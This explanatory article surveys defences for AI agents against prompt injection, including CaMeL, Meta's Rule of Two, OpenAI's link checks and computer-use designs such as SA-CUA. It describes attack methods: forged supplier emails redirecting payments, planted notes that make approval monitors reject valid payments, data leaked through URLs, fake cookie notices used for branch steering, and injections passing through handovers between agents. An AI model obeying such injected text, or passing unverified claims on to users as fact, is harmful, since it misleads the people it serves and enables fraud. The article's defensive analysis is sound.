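Suppose three of five agents must approve a change of bank details. If all five rely on the supplier's email, the resilience is 1, because one forged email can deceive them all. If each agent checks a different record and they share no other weakness, the resilience is 3. He and Yu prove that adding more agents cannot increase resilience while the required number of approvals stays the same. *EAIR* (2026) gives an example of human departments making the same mistake. Procurement, product and finance teams each approve a proposal by citing the same dashboard, and the company records their approvals as three independent confirmations.

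Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested AI models that check payments. In the main experiment, 12 small models from four families each checked payments against one of three sources of evidence. Each attack that reliably persuaded a model to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source and affected only the models that read that source. Sharing a source therefore mattered more than sharing a model family in this test. Three frontier models showed the same pattern.

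Zanolini recommends counting sources instead of approvals. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted approvals blocked 7.4% and was no safer. Suppose one agent reads the supplier's email, another checks the stored record and a third checks the supplier's own portal. A forged email would convince only the first agent. If the supplier really had changed banks, the email and the portal would agree, and the change could go through even though the stored record was out of date.

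Attackers can also use false claims to block legitimate payments. In Zanolini's tests, a planted note claiming that a supplier was under investigation could make small models of every family reject correct payments, whichever source they read. The three frontier models ignored such notes in all but one case. With one note, so few small models approved correct payments that no voting rule could have been both safe and reliable. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment fields solved this problem, because the note's wording does not affect its result. None of these checks would catch a deceived employee's request for a payment that matches every record.

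### Separating influence from dangerous actions

Security engineers often look for paths from a source to a sink. OpenAI defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here, the supplier's email is the source and the tool that edits bank details is the sink. The attacker needs both, so the operator can prevent the fraud by controlling the tool, even if the agent believes the email.

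OpenAI applies this reasoning to links. When an agent opens a web address, the website's owner receives the whole address, which can include private data. Radware's attack on ChatGPT worked this way. Limiting the agent to a list of trusted websites would not be enough protection, because many of them can forward a visitor to another site.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the exact address an agent is about to open. A separate program crawls the public web without access to any user's conversations and records the addresses it finds. If the address is on this list, it is unlikely to contain the user's private data, and the agent can open it. An address newly built from an employee's personal details would not be on the list, so the software would prompt the agent to try something else or show the user a warning.

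The agent's reason for opening the link does not affect the check, so a deadline cannot influence the result. But the check protects only against leaks through the address itself. OpenAI notes that a page may pass the check and still contain false or manipulative text, and the warning helps only if the user reads it before clicking.

A stricter option is to remove capabilities that an attacker could use. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that turns off some tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. Browsing then sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, but the agent also cannot look up anything that changed recently. OpenAI says most users do not need this setting.

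Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar reasoning into a simple design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The office agent has all three when it reads suppliers' emails, sees company records and can edit them. The operator could stop the agent from editing records while it reads the inbox, and have a person confirm any change. Accepting email only from known suppliers would be weaker, since an attacker may control a supplier's mailbox. Meta cautions that the rule covers only the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and that a user who approves everything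 would defeat it.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the request to summarize the morning's inbox, the steps would be:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarized and shows the result to the user.
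2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the eight emails.
3. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot change a record or send a message.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from the summary keeps these labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules and allows or refuses the call.

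The supplier's email cannot change the bank details here because the program has no step that changes them. The email's claims about this afternoon's payment run might fully deceive the second model, but that model can only affect the text of the summary.

The rules in the last step matter more when the user asks the agent to update supplier records from the morning's emails. The program now does include a step that changes bank details, and the attacker's account number would come from the email. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments that addresses this kind of attack:

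always: if the agent sends money, then neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text

A similar rule for supplier records would stop the fraud. It would also block new details that honest suppliers send by email, so the company would still need a call-back rule for real changes.

CaMeL checks its rules while the program runs, so it may do most of a long task before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, also checks the program before it starts. If some path through the program would break a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to write a better program.

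Neither version is much help with a request like "handle whatever the suppliers need", because the planning model would have to read the emails before it could plan. Such requests are also the most dangerous for ordinary agents. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content. The rates for the two more specific kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%.

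### CaMeL's security and its cost

CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in tests by several groups. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent delegates parts of each task to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, first without CaMeL and then with it protecting each agent separately. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL design.

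| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The researchers used no rules about where data may flow, so the improvement came entirely from fixing the plan in advance. The newest models had little room to improve in this test, but the attacks were not adapted to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score does not mean it would resist stronger attacks. CaMeL's protection, by contrast, does not depend on how persuasive the attack is.

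The few attacks that got through CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. Suppose one agent summarizes the supplier's email and a coordinating agent puts that summary into its instructions to a payments agent. The payments agent assumes those instructions come from its user, so its planning model treats the attacker's words as a trusted request. The attack works even though each agent follows CaMeL's design correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against the new version.

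CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of five models.

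The loss was greater in *SecureClaw* (2026), where CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers' own system completed 59. The result may understate what CaMeL can do, because the researchers had an interest in their own system doing better and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. Setup makes a large difference because CaMeL's planning model writes its program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe every tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

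### Agents that operate a screen

Committing to a plan in advance is harder for a computer-use agent, which looks at the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. The screen mixes trusted buttons with text from strangers, and a click can do almost anything, depending on where it lands.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A second model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. They report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counts as completed if any of five attempts works, but the figure was 28% with a single attempt.

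*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports better results from letting the planning model see part of the screen. Its system, SA-CUA, hides the whole screen at first, then reveals only the parts that outsiders cannot write to, such as menus and most buttons. If the agent needs a value from a hidden part, such as an email address, the software compares it with a trusted source, which might be the user's request, the planning model's own knowledge or a contact book. The attacker's text cannot influence the trusted value, so a convincing story does not help the attacker.

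The table gives results for agents based on the model Qwen3.8-27B. It shows attack success only for the unprotected agent because no attack succeeded against either protected system.

| Test | Attack success, unprotected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, Foerster and colleagues' design | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks with an injection nearby | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
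| Injections mixed into useful instructions | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| False values, such as a lookalike email address | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| General computer tasks, no attack | | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Website tasks, no attack | | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA did almost as well as the unprotected agent on the tests with attacks, but much worse on ordinary tasks. Part of the reason is that Seip and colleagues wrote or adapted most of the attack tests and designed the ways of checking values around such tasks. Many ordinary tasks depend on information that only a stranger can provide. If a user wants a used laptop in good condition, the seller's description of its condition may be the only one available.

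Comparing the sender's address with a contact book would catch a request from a lookalike address. But stored records cannot show whether a supplier's new account number is genuine, so someone still has to contact the supplier.

### What false content can still do

A false claim can still influence any choice that the plan leaves open. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker adds no new step and only affects which of the planned steps the agent takes. A second model that checked the screen could not reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking many harmless actions.

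Urgency could work in the same way. If a user asks the agent to forward urgent messages to the finance director and leave the rest for later, the plan has to route each email based on its content. A false deadline would then put the supplier's request at the top of the director's inbox, even though the agent did exactly what the user asked.

A false claim can also reach the user through a summary. CaMeL allows the second model to write anything in the summary, SA-CUA lets unchecked values appear in its answers, and Meta's rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response. An agent might therefore report that the supplier's bank details must change before this afternoon's payment run, without mentioning that the only evidence is the supplier's email. The user may then change the details by hand, which no limit on the agent's actions would prevent. *EAIR* lists a similar risk in companies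 that use several agents, where a claim of urgency is passed from one agent to another without its source and ends up looking like a verified fact.
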